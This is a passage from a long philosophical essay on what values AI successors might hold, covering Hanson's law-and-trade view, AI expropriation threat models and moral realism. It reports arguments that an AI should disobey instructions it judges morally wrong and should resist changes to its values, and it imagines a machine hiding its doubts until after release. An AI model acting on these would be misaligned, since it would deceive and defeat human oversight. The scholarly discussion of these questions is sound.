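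When Grace asks whether we should try to reduce the risk that our descendants forget what matters to us, Hanson says that this seems neither feasible nor fair. The fairness objection would apply even if we could control their values. He notes that we raise children to be like us but let them choose some of what they become. Nor did anyone in 1960 try to settle what all later computers could be like, and he thinks it would have gone badly if they had. His appeal to fairness is a moral claim that doesn't follow from his theory of how values spread.

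### Culture without enough selection

Hanson does worry about some changes in values. In recent years he has argued that the cultural processes behind our shared values are "badly broken", a phrase that readers on Overcoming Bias quote back to him. Another of his posts ends, "Beware value change." In it he accepts that change can be good if people check each one properly, but he thinks that much more change than that is very bad, and that the harm may take a long time to show.

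Hanson's worry follows from his account of selection among cultures. Suppose a hundred valleys each have their own marriage customs, and one valley adopts a custom that leaves it with very few children. Its neighbours eventually take over the empty farms, and the custom dies out. But if all hundred valleys share one culture and adopt the custom together, there are no neighbours to replace them, so nothing removes the mistake. Hanson thinks the modern world is getting close to the second case. One of the main points of his interview in The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025) is that a world monoculture is a historical anomaly.

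The symptom Hanson stresses most is the worldwide fall in fertility. His readers infer that he has in mind things like late marriage and long education, although one regular reader notes that he seems to call these maladaptive only because they reduce births. He fears that civilisations may go on rising and falling indefinitely without some new way to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation".

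In what appears to be his own opening line to a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson is "a bit more optimistic" about solving cultural drift if broadly human-level AI, or ems, arrive before our civilisation falls. A commenter there drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that if modern culture stops people from replacing themselves, this is a better reason to roll back both AI and the culture than to let ourselves die out and accept it because machines have taken our place.

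### Whether adaptive means good

A value is adaptive if holding it helps its holders, or copies of the value itself, to last and multiply. Everyone can agree that this matters as a condition of survival. For there to be music in a million years, beings who make music must still exist then. Hanson tells Grace that his most confident prediction is that our descendants will be adaptive to their circumstances. This is a safe prediction because beings who aren't adaptive tend not to have descendants.

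Hanson goes further with Mowshowitz, again in Lantz's paraphrase. He calls a group "fertile" if favouring it spreads your genes or your memes, meaning ideas and habits that people copy from one another. Your family is fertile. Your own generation isn't, if you favour it over later ones, and neither are the people of Earth, if you favour them over future people in space. He says the same of favouring biological humans over AIs, because AIs could carry on many of our memes, such as a preference for democracy over autocracy. Loyalty to biology is therefore not adaptive, since creatures loyal to their lineage will outcompete those loyal to their present form, and he suggests that maybe we should endorse it less for that reason.

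Even if Hanson is right about who will win, it doesn't follow that we should endorse the winners' values. That conclusion also requires the claim that winning is what matters, which is a claim in first-order ethics and needs its own defence. Suppose people on one island spend their evenings singing and couples have two children, while people on another have given up singing to fish and couples have three. After some centuries the fishing people fill both islands. They were better adapted, but hardly anyone would say that this alone made their way of life better.

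One reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objects that "broken" is already a value word, and that you can criticise a person's values only by appealing to something else they care about. Another admits to being misaligned by evolution's standards and has no wish to become aligned. Hanson holds that you are not your values, since you existed before you adopted them. A third reader replies that whatever you consult to check whether your values still serve you sounds a lot like another value.

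Hanson could accept most of this. Many people want grandchildren, or want their language or their ideas to last, and they may not have noticed that their other values are making these things less likely. If so, he is telling them something useful. But in that case the falling birth rate is bad because it frustrates something they want, and a person who wants none of these things need not care about it.

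Hanson's own preferences suggest that he doesn't judge selection by adaptiveness alone. One of his critics argues that cultural drift corrects itself, because groups with many children, such as the Amish, will replace everyone else. If only adaptiveness mattered, this would be a good outcome even if most of our civilisation fell along the way, but Hanson wants a way to adapt without mass death.

He also tells Mowshowitz that a future of vast uniformity would be pretty disappointing, and that he hopes for many complex parts interacting. He would rather our descendants fill the nearest million galaxies and become very weird than keep our values and slowly decay around the sun. When Mowshowitz asks how bad AI would have to be before he wished nobody had built it, he sets a very low bar. He would have to think the outcome worse than humanity going on for some number of years and then dying out.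 These are substantive preferences about the future, and selection can't justify them.

### Values we got by accident

People are also tempted to conclude from Hanson's history that we may have no good reason to preserve our values if they came from genes, farming and luck.

Hanson tells Grace that you might not mind if a particular song disappeared, as long as people still liked hip hop. You might not mind losing hip hop if there were still music, or even losing music if people enjoyed something else that took skill and impressed them. He can't find a principle for deciding where to stop. He also suggests that the values that might go away are what he calls "spandrels", side effects of adaptation with no function of their own. Grace replies that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value.

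Grace seems to be right that accident alone is no objection. Suppose a woman met her husband because she missed a train. If she had caught it, she might have married someone else and been just as happy, but this gives her no reason to leave him, because she loves him for what he is like. In the same way, a different history could have given us different music, and we can know this without caring any less about ours.

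The accidental origin of a value matters more when the value depends on a belief. Someone who worships the moon because her parents did may start to doubt that it is a god when she learns that people in the next valley worship the sun for the same reason. Her upbringing would have convinced her whether or not it was true. One commenter under Hanson's post about broken culture spent years trying to live as a utilitarian. It began with a puzzle in which the commenter agreed to pull a lever to save more people and then, to be consistent, agreed to push a man off a bridge. The commenter felt "moral vertigo" on realizing that they would have refused both if the bridge case had come first. That reaction was justified if the aim was to find a correct answer.

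Philosophers extend this doubt to evolution's influence on moral belief in general. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad describe evolutionary debunking arguments as arguments that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that debunks them. How far the doubt extends depends on whether there is a moral truth that we could have missed.

But the argument from accident gives us no reason to prefer a successor's values to ours, because its values would also come from competition, luck and whatever technology happened to turn up. If accidental origins disqualify a value, they disqualify both sets, and we have no values left for choosing between them.

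Evolutionary explanations of our values don't give us more reason to endorse adaptive values than spandrels, which are by-products of selection. Hanson tells Mowshowitz that if a theory predicts he will favour his family, this might give him some reason to endorse doing so. He lists race alongside family among fertile groups. Yet he points out to Aaronson that our society has strong norms against racial partiality, even though evolution could select for it. Most of us think those norms are an improvement, and explaining why people favour their own race doesn't change that.

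### What counts as an heir

Hanson's view is hardest on **the changed humans** over their survival, which the other standards hardly cover. He doesn't object if they have strange gods, no privacy, or no grief for their dead. He expects such changes and thinks it only fair to let them choose. But on his view they have failed if their values leave them with so few children that their civilisation collapses, even if we might have found those values admirable.

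Hanson would probably welcome the alien traders more warmly than anyone else in this dispute. If we built them, they may have inherited our languages, our designs and some of our old arguments. In one conversation he says he expects AIs to go on arguing sincerely about Plato and Aristotle forever. He would count such minds as descendants, and he expects any sufficiently distant descendants to want things we can't understand. If some other species built the traders, they fall outside our lineage, and the case for welcoming them would have to rest on law and trade.

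The paperclip maximiser is the awkward case for Hanson. He doesn't believe that selection would ever produce one, but if one existed, had beaten every rival and could hold its ground for a billion years, it would be about as adaptive as anything could be. He also can't easily object that it lacks experience, because he thinks there isn't much to say about which complex things are conscious. He could still call a universe of paperclips disappointing, for the same reason he dislikes uniformity. But that reason is his own taste for complexity, and the machine could thrive without sharing it.

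## Hanson on law and trade among agents with different values

Hanson's theory of selection predicts who will inherit the future, but he rarely uses it when advising people on how to live alongside those heirs. Instead, he argues as an economist and asks whether everyone involved can get more of what they want.

### Counting what everyone wants

Suppose a woman would pay up to £50 to be rid of her neighbour's tree, and he would accept as little as £30 to cut it down. If she pays him £40, each of them gains £10 by their own reckoning. An economist can recommend this deal without knowing whether she wants light for her tomatoes or hates trees. When nobody can get more of what they want unless someone else gets less, the parties have reached the Pareto frontier. They may still haggle over the price, since any price between £30 and £50 would suit both of them better than leaving the tree alone.

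Hanson wants economists to count as many wants as they can, whoever has them. In *Efficient Isn’t Moral*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he includes those of slave-owners, racists, robots, animals and people who may never exist. Other people's moral offence counts too, and he expects there to be enough of it to stop racists from getting much of what they want. If a racist would pay £100 for a segregated bus and thirty people would each pay £10 to prevent it, they outbid him by £200. If only five people would pay that, he outbids them by £50. The result also depends on wealth, because people with no money can't outbid anyone, however much they care.

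Under Yudkowsky's theory, the alien traders' incomprehensible projects have no value in themselves, but an economist counts them just as she counts the tomatoes. If she measures wants by what each side would pay, and the traders are much richer than we are, she will usually give their projects more weight than ours.

The economist Adam Ozimek objected that if the preferences of people who don't exist count, society's first priority should be to create as many of them as possible, perhaps by compulsory pregnancy. Successors make the problem worse, because a factory could produce a trillion minds that each want one paperclip, then give them the paperclips. Hanson insists that efficiency is a tool for finding deals and that using it to choose moral acts is a mistake.

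### Advice or morality

Hanson doesn't say what "right" means or whether moral claims can be true, so he isn't making a metaethical claim. A moral realist and an error theorist could hire the same economist to settle their dispute about the tree.

Hanson calls his approach "dealism". *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy* distinguishes it from preference utilitarianism, the first-order view that it is morally good to give everyone more of what they want. A dealist doesn't claim this, but observes that people want many things, including to be moral, and sometimes accept a little less morality to get more of something else. All these people can use an adviser who finds deals that each of them would prefer.

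Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, reads him differently. In 2009 he asked on Econlib why Hanson was so humble about his factual knowledge but so confident in his "One Moral Principle", by which Caplan meant maximising efficiency. In a 2012 post there, Caplan quoted Hanson as saying that most of his closest colleagues think about policy in terms of morals, while many of his students prefer to think in terms of deals.

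Hanson's distinction works well for the tree, where both neighbours already exist and each wants something, but less well when people are deciding which successors to build. They are then choosing who the parties will be, and they don't have to bargain with minds that nobody has made. Hanson is giving advice if he says only that we would do well to trade with alien minds once they exist. But if he says that a future full of satisfied alien minds would be good, he is making a first-order claim, and Caplan can fairly ask him to defend it.

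### Choosing a country

Hanson applied this way of thinking to successors in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He had asked his students what sort of future robots they wanted, and most wanted weak ones that would stay below humans in status. At a workshop the same week, two dozen experts were willing to accept powerful robots but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point.

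Hanson asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. People would want to know whether they could earn a living there, what things cost, and whether anyone was likely to rob or kill them. Hardly anyone would look for a country of short, sickly people or study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Someone choosing where to retire would care less about jobs but just as much about robbery.

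As long as robots are roughly as capable as we are, Hanson wants them to be productive and law-abiding, like good immigrants. Once they far surpass us, we will have few skills to offer and will live off what we own, like retirees. He hopes our "retirement income" will buy a comfortable place from which to watch whatever strange world they make. He says we shouldn't care much what robots want if they get it mainly through trade.

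The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that a powerful AI with the wrong values would lead to disaster, at least by the standard of our own values. Hanson replied in April 2010 with *Seek Peace, Not Values*, pointing out that shared values can make conflict worse. If you and a richer neighbour both love sea views, he will outbid you for the house on the cliff, but if he prefers mountains you can have it. After readers protested, Hanson added that he wasn't saying values make no difference. He thought worrying about how far robots' values differ from ours distracts people from keeping the peace.

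### What one per cent is worth

In the comments on Overcoming Bias, a reader Hanson calls Wei agreed that strong property rights might save us from extinction. But he thought peace alone would leave us with "only a small share of the pie", whereas getting the AIs' values right would give us everything.

If humans end up with 1% of all resources and the law secures that share forever, how much we have lost depends on how value grows with resources. The table compares three people's views, using a scale where humans having everything is worth 100.

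| View of value | Value of a secure 1% | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa: half a per cent of resources would provide 95, through long lives, friends and gardens | At least 95 | At most 5 |
| Omar: each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount, and everything is twenty such steps above the bare minimum | 90 (eighteen steps out of twenty) | 10 |
| Piet: value grows in proportion to resources, because more resources can support more happy people | 1 | 99 |

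Piet's loss is relative to what was possible, not to what people have today. If the economy grew a thousandfold, 1% of it would be ten times today's entire economy. Hanson expects something similar if emulated human brains take over the economy. In his account for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, all humans soon have to retire, but collectively they are rich and quickly get richer. He is also unmoved by the general worry that AI will redistribute wealth, replying in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that any large social change might do that.

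Rosa and Piet could agree on every forecast and still want different policies. Suppose that working on law gives us an 80% chance of a secure 1%, that working on values gives us a 10% chance of everything, and that failure leaves us with nothing. Working on law is then worth at least 76 (0.8 × 95) to Rosa but only 0.8 to Piet, while working on values is worth 10 to each of them. Hanson told Wei that he saw "almost no chance" of solving values so well that we get everything, but Piet would still prefer working on values if that chance were above 0.8%.

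Yudkowsky seems closer to Piet. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith describes him as "sufficiently galaxy-eating" that his account of AI risk can look like a fight over whose favourite pattern will fill the universe. Hanson is only partly like Rosa. He too would like our descendants to fill a million galaxies, but he doesn't think the other 99% is wasted merely because somebody else has it. If Piet thought resources in the traders' hands were worth 30% as much as in ours, the same future would be worth 1 + 0.3 × 99, or 30.7. Whether he should think so depends partly on the moral weight of conscious successors.

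So even if law never fails, it is a great comfort to Rosa and very little to Piet. How much it should comfort anyone is a question of first-order ethics, which Hanson can't settle by pointing out that trade works.

### Why the strong might keep the law

Most commenters on the 2009 post asked why powerful robots wouldn't simply kill us. Hanson answered the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, quoting his 1994 essay. He argued that short people could kill all the tall people, but they know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Workers could also kill retirees and take their savings. Such an attack would be difficult to organise, and if it succeeded, everyone would have more reason to fear another.

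Suppose AIs own 99% of everything and humans own 1%. Robbing us would make the AIs about 1% richer. Even if the robbery cost nothing to carry out, they would lose on balance if it raised each AI's chance of later losing everything by more than about one percentage point. Piet is disappointed that the human share is so small, but a small share also gives the AIs less reason to rob us.

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace asks how much law depends on human kindness. She describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with anyone whom someone else tries to dominate. Even without empathy, would-be robbers would have to recruit a majority before anyone reported them, and each recruit would have to worry about being the next victim. She admits that human societies are poor evidence on this question, since sociopaths live mostly among people who aren't sociopaths.

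She also finds two situations in which law would fail. An agent more powerful than everyone else combined does not need law. And if an obvious line separates humans from robots, the robots may all expect a robbery of humans to stop there. They would then have little fear of being robbed next, so even our 1% would be worth taking.

Yudkowsky and Soares use that second situation against Hanson's kind of argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They point out that nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hen, and argue that AIs could likewise respect one another's property without respecting ours. AIs may also be able to inspect each other's minds, so they might not need to judge one another by how they treat us. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership in a world of superintelligences to a city whose laws give most of the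 property to mice. Nobody could say when the city's humans would take over, but the arrangement wouldn't last. Carlsmith similarly thinks Hanson assumes too much in expecting the law to restrain AIs that have most of the hard power.

The hen seems a better comparison than the retiree. Workers have a personal reason to protect retirees, because they expect to retire themselves, but farmers have no such reason to protect hens. AIs might expect newer AIs to overtake them, which would give them a reason to protect obsolete owners. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that everyone will fear being next if expropriation becomes normal. But ageing AIs could agree to protect only ageing AIs, which would leave humans unprotected.

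Hanson wants to avoid drawing a line between humans and robots. He wants them to live intermingled, form alliances with each other, and use the same institutions for disputes among robots as for disputes between robots and humans. He also wants robots to gain power gradually, respecting the law at each step. Under these conditions, he sees no more reason for robots to exterminate us than for us to exterminate everyone over a hundred years old. The conditions are demanding, and Yudkowsky expects AI to arrive in a way that violates the last one.

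Other writers have since tried to design such an arrangement. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma under present law. Each side does best by disempowering the other, whatever the other side does, even though conflict would do both great harm. They propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property, so that AIs have more to gain from peace. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi makes the related argument that AIs who relied on our property system would not want to undermine it by robbing us.

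A reader of the LessWrong post *AI rights for human safety* asked Salib and Goldstein whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. They replied that much depends on whether humans keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something. But even a comparative advantage may not pay enough to live on. Hanson gives the example of horses, most of which were no longer worth the cost of keeping once cars replaced them. This is why he relies on savings and cares so much that the law protects them.

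Successors could also impoverish us without breaking the law. A commenter on another of Hanson's posts imagines a hundred trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it rusts metal and feeds fires. The AIs subsidise oxygen for everyone alive who needs it, but anyone born later has to buy it at the market price. The commenter adds that hyperinflation could wipe out humans' savings. Under Grace's definition, a vote to rob a minority would breach the law, but the minority would still need someone strong enough to enforce that definition.

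### How long the law would have to hold

Fast minds make all this harder. Hanson's ems would live through millennia in a single human year. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* (2016), Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property. With a hundred generations a year, humans would face an annual risk of about 39% (1 − 0.995^100).

Hanson replied that he had called a comfortable retirement "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling people not to worry. Caplan said, correctly, that this didn't answer his argument. But Caplan's figure assumes the risk never falls. If each generation that kept the law made the next one half as likely to break it, the total risk would stay below 1%, no matter how many generations followed.

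Hanson gives a reason to expect some such fall. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he argues that people should start enforcing retirement and bequest contracts consistently now, so that later generations would hesitate to break them for fear that other contracts would unravel too. He accepts that this might fail. Chalmers's ideal was an AI whose values would provably stay benign for ever, in itself and in every system it built. Hanson thinks that even attempting this would require far stricter control than enforcing contracts.

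He also points out that law, trade and treaties have historically kept the peace with powerful foreigners much better than attempts to change their values. One reader objected that AIs aren't foreigners, because we will create them as we do children, and instilling values in children works fairly well. That is a good reason to try both instilling values in AIs and relying on law and trade. Hanson agreed that both can help, but he and Wei disagreed about which to try first.

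### The successors as neighbours

The changed humans do well by the economist's standard if they get what they want and keep their bargains with one another. Few of us will be alive for them to rob, but we can still make deals with them through our wills. A grandmother might leave money to any descendant who still speaks Welsh. Hanson would count her wish after her death, though one of his readers objected that the dead can't take part in deals. If we want our descendants to go on grieving, that also counts, but so does their own wish to stop, which they will have more money to back.

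The alien traders are almost exactly the successors Hanson asked for. They keep their contracts, and they will compete with us less if they want things we don't. Rosa could live happily beside them without learning what they were doing. Piet would still regret the other 99%, unless he came to value what they did with it.

Counting every want looks worst in the case of the paperclip maximiser. Hanson writes that economic welfare is about satisfying preferences, not about giving people experiences, so he can't exclude the machine on the grounds that it feels nothing. At the Foresight Institute's seminar *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, the computer scientist Mark Miller suggested judging AIs' preferences by their actions, and the machine's actions reveal a very clear preference. If it owned nearly everything, it could outbid all of us. Hanson could say that our horror counts against it, as it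 does against the racist, but people with 1% of the money may not be able to pay enough to stop it.

Carlsmith reports that Hanson usually responds to the paperclip example by predicting that AI values won't be that alien. If that prediction is wrong, Hanson can still repeat that efficiency isn't morality, so satisfying the machine's preference is no reason to call its future good.

The law might still make the machine a tolerable neighbour if it were one agent among many and couldn't defeat the rest, because it would have to buy its steel like everyone else. But if it were stronger than all of them together, it would take our 1% as soon as that yielded more paperclips than trading with us.

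## Moral realism: whether successors would find the moral truth

A machine powerful enough to take everything we have left might also be intelligent enough to see that taking it is wrong. Moral realists have a particular reason to hope so, because they believe some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, minds far better than ours should discover more of these truths than we have and, the argument continues, will do what they know is right. So if our successors' values shock us, they may have learned something we haven't, and we would be foolish to fix their values in advance, just as medieval astronomers would have been foolish to forbid their descendants to doubt that the sun goes round the earth.

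### Yudkowsky's first view

Yudkowsky believed something like this as a teenager. When somebody on a mailing list suggested in 1998 that the right values be programmed into a superintelligence, he replied that it should seek "*correct* answers, not a particular set of answers" (quoted in Zenarchy, 1998).

A year earlier he had worked out an argument for building a superintelligence, which he reconstructs with some pain in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on Read the Sequences:

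1. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. Nothing we do then makes any difference, so we can leave this case out of our calculations.
2. We should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though we don't know what it is.
3. Humans are still arguing about the meaning of life, so the problem is probably too hard for them, and they need a superintelligence to solve it.
4. Some people object that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. They must think either that wiping out humanity is right or that nothing is right, and if nothing is right they have no grounds for objecting.

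Yudkowsky now says he couldn't count the flaws in this. He had treated utility as a substance that outcomes contain in some absolute amount, when only the differences in utility between outcomes affect a choice. If every outcome were worth 100, choosing between them would matter no more than if they were all worth zero.

His larger mistake was to think of "should" as a pure force that makes minds act, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, on Read the Sequences, he describes the error as equating "right" with "universally compelling argument". When he later concluded that no argument compels every possible mind, he stopped equating the two rather than give up the idea of "right".

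The fourth step then fails because it ignores the possibility that no argument binds every mind but humanity's survival still matters enormously to us. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a superintelligence would find the meaning of life and act on it, which we score at +100, and a 90% chance that there is no such meaning and the machine kills everyone. The young Yudkowsky would score the second outcome at zero, so building the machine would be worth +10. If everyone's death counts as −50 even in a universe without a meaning, building it is worth 10 − 45, or −35.

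He also blames his standards. He was good at finding flaws in other people's arguments, and he thinks he would have found the flaw in his own if he had wanted to.

### Three premises

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström separates the assumptions behind the hopeful argument. He was answering the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who had argued that a machine better than us at every kind of thinking would also be better at ethics, and so would notice that it shouldn't kill people to make paperclips.

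Häggström replies that a machine reconsidering its goal needs some way to compare goals, and a paperclip maximiser can only compare them by how many paperclips each would produce. It will nearly always make more paperclips if it keeps its current goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that, by some deeper measure, preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so had never been a true paperclip maximiser, because its real goal had been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do.

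To his credit, Häggström admits that this answer is slightly circular. It assumes that a very intelligent mind can have a fixed goal of that kind, which a strong enough version of moral realism would deny. He calls this version the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because it requires three things to be true:

- Moral truths exist.
- Any sufficiently intelligent mind can learn them.
- Any such mind that learns them will act on them.

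Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström is sceptical of the combination but gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose someone gives the first claim a credence of 0.5, the second 0.8 if the first is true, and the third 0.3 if the first two are true. Her credence that all three are true is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.12.

| Possibility | Credence |
|---|---|
| There are no moral truths | 0.50 |
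| Moral truths exist, but intelligence isn't enough to learn them | 0.10 |
| Intelligent minds can learn them but needn't act on them | 0.28 |
| Intelligent minds can learn them and will act on them | 0.12 |

The result shows that a person can think realism is as likely as not, and moral truth fairly easy to find, yet have little reason to expect every clever successor to follow it. The third claim lowers the result most. If she raised her credence in it to 0.9, the result would be 0.36.

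The other 0.88 includes outcomes in which successors might treat us well, because their makers trained them to or because the law protects us. Some outcomes within the 0.12 may be bad for us, since nobody knows what the moral truth requires. Häggström considers the possibility that it is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and suffering count. A machine that acted on this would rearrange all the matter it could into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. It would replace us, because human brains fall far short of that.

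In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom suggested a compromise for anyone who believed this theory but could still choose the machine's values. We would let the machine convert almost the whole accessible universe and keep one galaxy, perhaps the Milky Way, for ourselves. If the Tall Order holds, we can't choose the machine's values, so this compromise isn't available to us.

### Knowing what is right without doing it

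The third claim is the hardest to believe. The Pebblesorters' AI could know which heaps were correct and have no interest in building them, so a realist has to explain why moral truths are different.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, is more hopeful than most about "natural alignment", her term for AIs coming to share our values without being forced to. She compares moral truths to theorems, which a human, an AI and an alien would all prove alike, and thinks that if such truths exist, there is a decent chance of agreement. But she also says that recognising an obligation doesn't compel an agent to fulfil it. A free agent can do wrong, which is why we can blame it. So on her account, even if moral realism is true, successors who know what is right might not do it.

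Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, also distinguishes being able to work out what is right from intending to do it. He requires both for an AI to have an ethics of its own.

A weaker version of the third claim is much more plausible. Knowing the moral truth may move minds that already want to do whatever is right. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe two versions of Alice, who thinks that helping the poor is best. One would switch if she learned that something else was better, while the other simply wants to help the poor and would carry on. Both may be admirable, but only the first would act on whatever new moral truth she learned.

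If successors need to be like the first Alice, somebody has to make them that way. The hopeful argument then becomes a proposal about which value to give them, much like the one in Yudkowsky's message to the mailing list, and is no longer a reason to leave their values alone.

Sekatskaya offers a second route to natural alignment, which doesn't depend on moral realism. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both had to swim fast. In the same way, any minds that have to cooperate may arrive at similar rules, such as a rule against killing members of their own group. But that rule doesn't protect anyone outside the group. Humans have it too, and according to Forethought we slaughter about 200 million chickens a day.

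She knows that AIs may stop needing us, and asks why a machine that could rewrite itself wouldn't delete any concern for humans. In reply she imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop you caring about babies. If you care about them, you will refuse it, even for a reward. She argues that an AI that wholeheartedly shared our concern for one another would refuse its own version of the pill, but not if we had imposed that concern by threatening to retrain it.

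This is a good reason to think that kind values can last. But Häggström's paperclip maximiser would keep its goal for the same reason, since with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips. This reasoning protects whatever values a mind already has, so we can't use it to predict which values successors will start with.

Sekatskaya also concludes that if moral truths exist and an AI discovers that our instructions conflict with them, the AI has a duty to disobey.

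### Whether reflection would bring minds together

If there is one moral truth and reflection leads to it, people who reflect carefully should come to share more values. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and want to bring it about. A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought that even a world dictator probably would, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt it.

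People already agree about a great deal, including the value of health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so we learn little from this agreement about what people want them for. People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the American government put it under intense pressure, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. They may well be right, but the government's pressure would have worked whether or not polygamy was wrong.

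Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever way each of them went. You can't infer from this where they will be after a hundred miles. A realist can reply that the walkers share a destination, the moral truth. That may be right, but she needs evidence for it other than their closeness so far, which the short distance already explains.

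The best evidence that our successors would find the moral truth seems to be past moral progress, especially the end of slavery and the spread of civil rights. Even if these changes were progress, whatever caused them may not correct the moral errors that remain. Enslaved people and women protested, organised and argued for themselves, but chickens can't, and digital minds designed to enjoy servitude might never complain of it.

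Superintelligent advisers could correct errors of fact and reasoning, but people might still end up disagreeing as much as the two Martas. Others may not care to act on the result.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out to Häggström a possibility between all minds converging on the same values and no convergence at all. Minds that keep revising their goals might settle into one of a few stable sets of values, as marbles on a hilly tray roll into one of a few hollows. The makers of a successor then wouldn't need to get its values exactly right, as long as it started with values that would settle into the right set.

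### Why a realist may be more afraid

In the table above, the cases where moral truths exist total 0.50, and those where they exist but clever successors might not follow them total 0.38. A realist has more to fear from these latter cases than she might expect. Suppose our successors create billions of digital servants who enjoy their servitude, and this is truly wrong. The realist would say that its wrongness doesn't depend on anyone's perspective, so it would be wrong even if the servants and their owners approved of it and nobody who might have objected was still alive.

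Carlsmith thinks anti-realism is more likely, but he agrees that if there is a moral truth, it is overwhelmingly important not to lose sight of it. He takes realism more seriously than many people in these debates do. He thinks the strongest objection to realism is that we seem to have no way of learning moral facts, but he points out that much the same puzzle arises about mathematics and consciousness.

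### Lewis's poultry-keepers

In *The Abolition of Man*, written in the 1940s, the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis argued that cultures everywhere have recognised an objective moral law, which he called the Tao. He feared that a later generation would stop believing in it and learn to control human nature completely. A few of its members, the "conditioners", would then decide what everyone after them values.

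Older generations also tried to shape their children, but Lewis thought they did it differently. A Roman father who believes that dying for one's country is noble, and teaches his son to believe it, is like a grown bird teaching a young one to fly, because father and son live under the same moral law. A father who doesn't believe it, but finds it useful for his son to, is more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

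In *On the Abolition of Man*, Carlsmith points out that the programmers in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition look rather like Lewis's conditioners. If Lewis is right about the Tao, such people might choose values that it condemns. Carlsmith guesses that Lewis would call them tyrants even if they happened to choose well, because they would be acting on their own preferences rather than on a law that binds them and the people they create equally.

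Carlsmith replies that a world without the Tao might be unpleasant, but that this is no evidence that the Tao exists. If it doesn't exist, Lewis's reasoning implies that every parent does wrong, since any lesson parents teach then comes from their own will, and a small child may have no settled values for them to respect.

Carlsmith also thinks Lewis is wrong about freedom. Suppose you can create either Alice, who wants paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy, and whichever you create will get a machine that can make either paperclips or joy. You create Bob because you know he will choose joy. Lewis would say that you have decided for him and left him less free. But nobody threatens Bob or tampers with his brain. He can think for as long as he likes, and he chooses joy because he loves it. If you learned that someone had created you because they foresaw what you would want, you would still be just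 as free to quit your job.

This seems right about Bob, but Carlsmith admits that AI developers don't simply create Bob. They adjust the same network over and over, and an early version may already have values that it would rather keep. Changing those values looks more like breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain while she sleeps. Carlsmith adds that knowing the moral truth wouldn't automatically excuse this, just as Christians can believe their religion is true without approving of the Inquisition.

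### If evolution gave us our values

Evolutionary debunking arguments challenge a realist who assumes that we know roughly what is right and that the danger lies in successors who don't. Dale and Saad explain these arguments with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it.

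In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street turned this kind of doubt into a dilemma for realists. Natural selection has strongly influenced what we value, so a realist must say whether that influence was related to the moral truth. If it wasn't, our values could match the truth only by luck. If it was, then presumably our ancestors survived better because they grasped moral truths. But a simpler explanation is that parents who felt they ought to feed their children had more surviving children, and the feeling would have had that effect whether or not it was true.

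Street's own solution was to give up realism. Anyone who remains a realist has to ask why she should trust her values over a successor's. As with the argument from accident, the doubt applies to both sets of values. A successor that learned its values from human writing would also inherit our mistakes.

A successor might still be better than us at noticing particular distortions. Some philosophers use debunking arguments only against certain values, such as selfishness or putting our own species first. Dale and Saad imagine that humans are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors. If so, part of our unease about alien successors is prejudice, though our objection to their killing us doesn't depend on it.

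The most sweeping version of the argument leaves people who build AI with almost no basis for choosing its values. If evolution has corrupted all our values, an engineer shouldn't just build them into a machine. She might instead tell it to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, but her view that this is a good instruction is itself a value judgment, so the argument undermines it too. Dale and Saad suggest that such sweeping arguments may be the least plausible, because it can be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so many beliefs at once.

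The machine may also encounter these arguments. If its developers keep them out of its training, it will probably find them on the internet later and may change its values. If they train it to accept every such argument, it will soon abandon the values they wanted. They would have to teach it to tell good arguments from bad, and it could still go wrong. After learning that favouring one's own species is a relic of tribal life, it might conclude the same about caring for friends and family. It might also hide its doubts until after its release, like a child from a strict religious home who waits until she has left to question her faith.

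Such a change might count as growth under the test built on coherent extrapolated volition, since the machine would have learned facts about evolution and followed an argument. A realist would still ask whether the machine's values were now closer to the moral truth.

### The wager on realism

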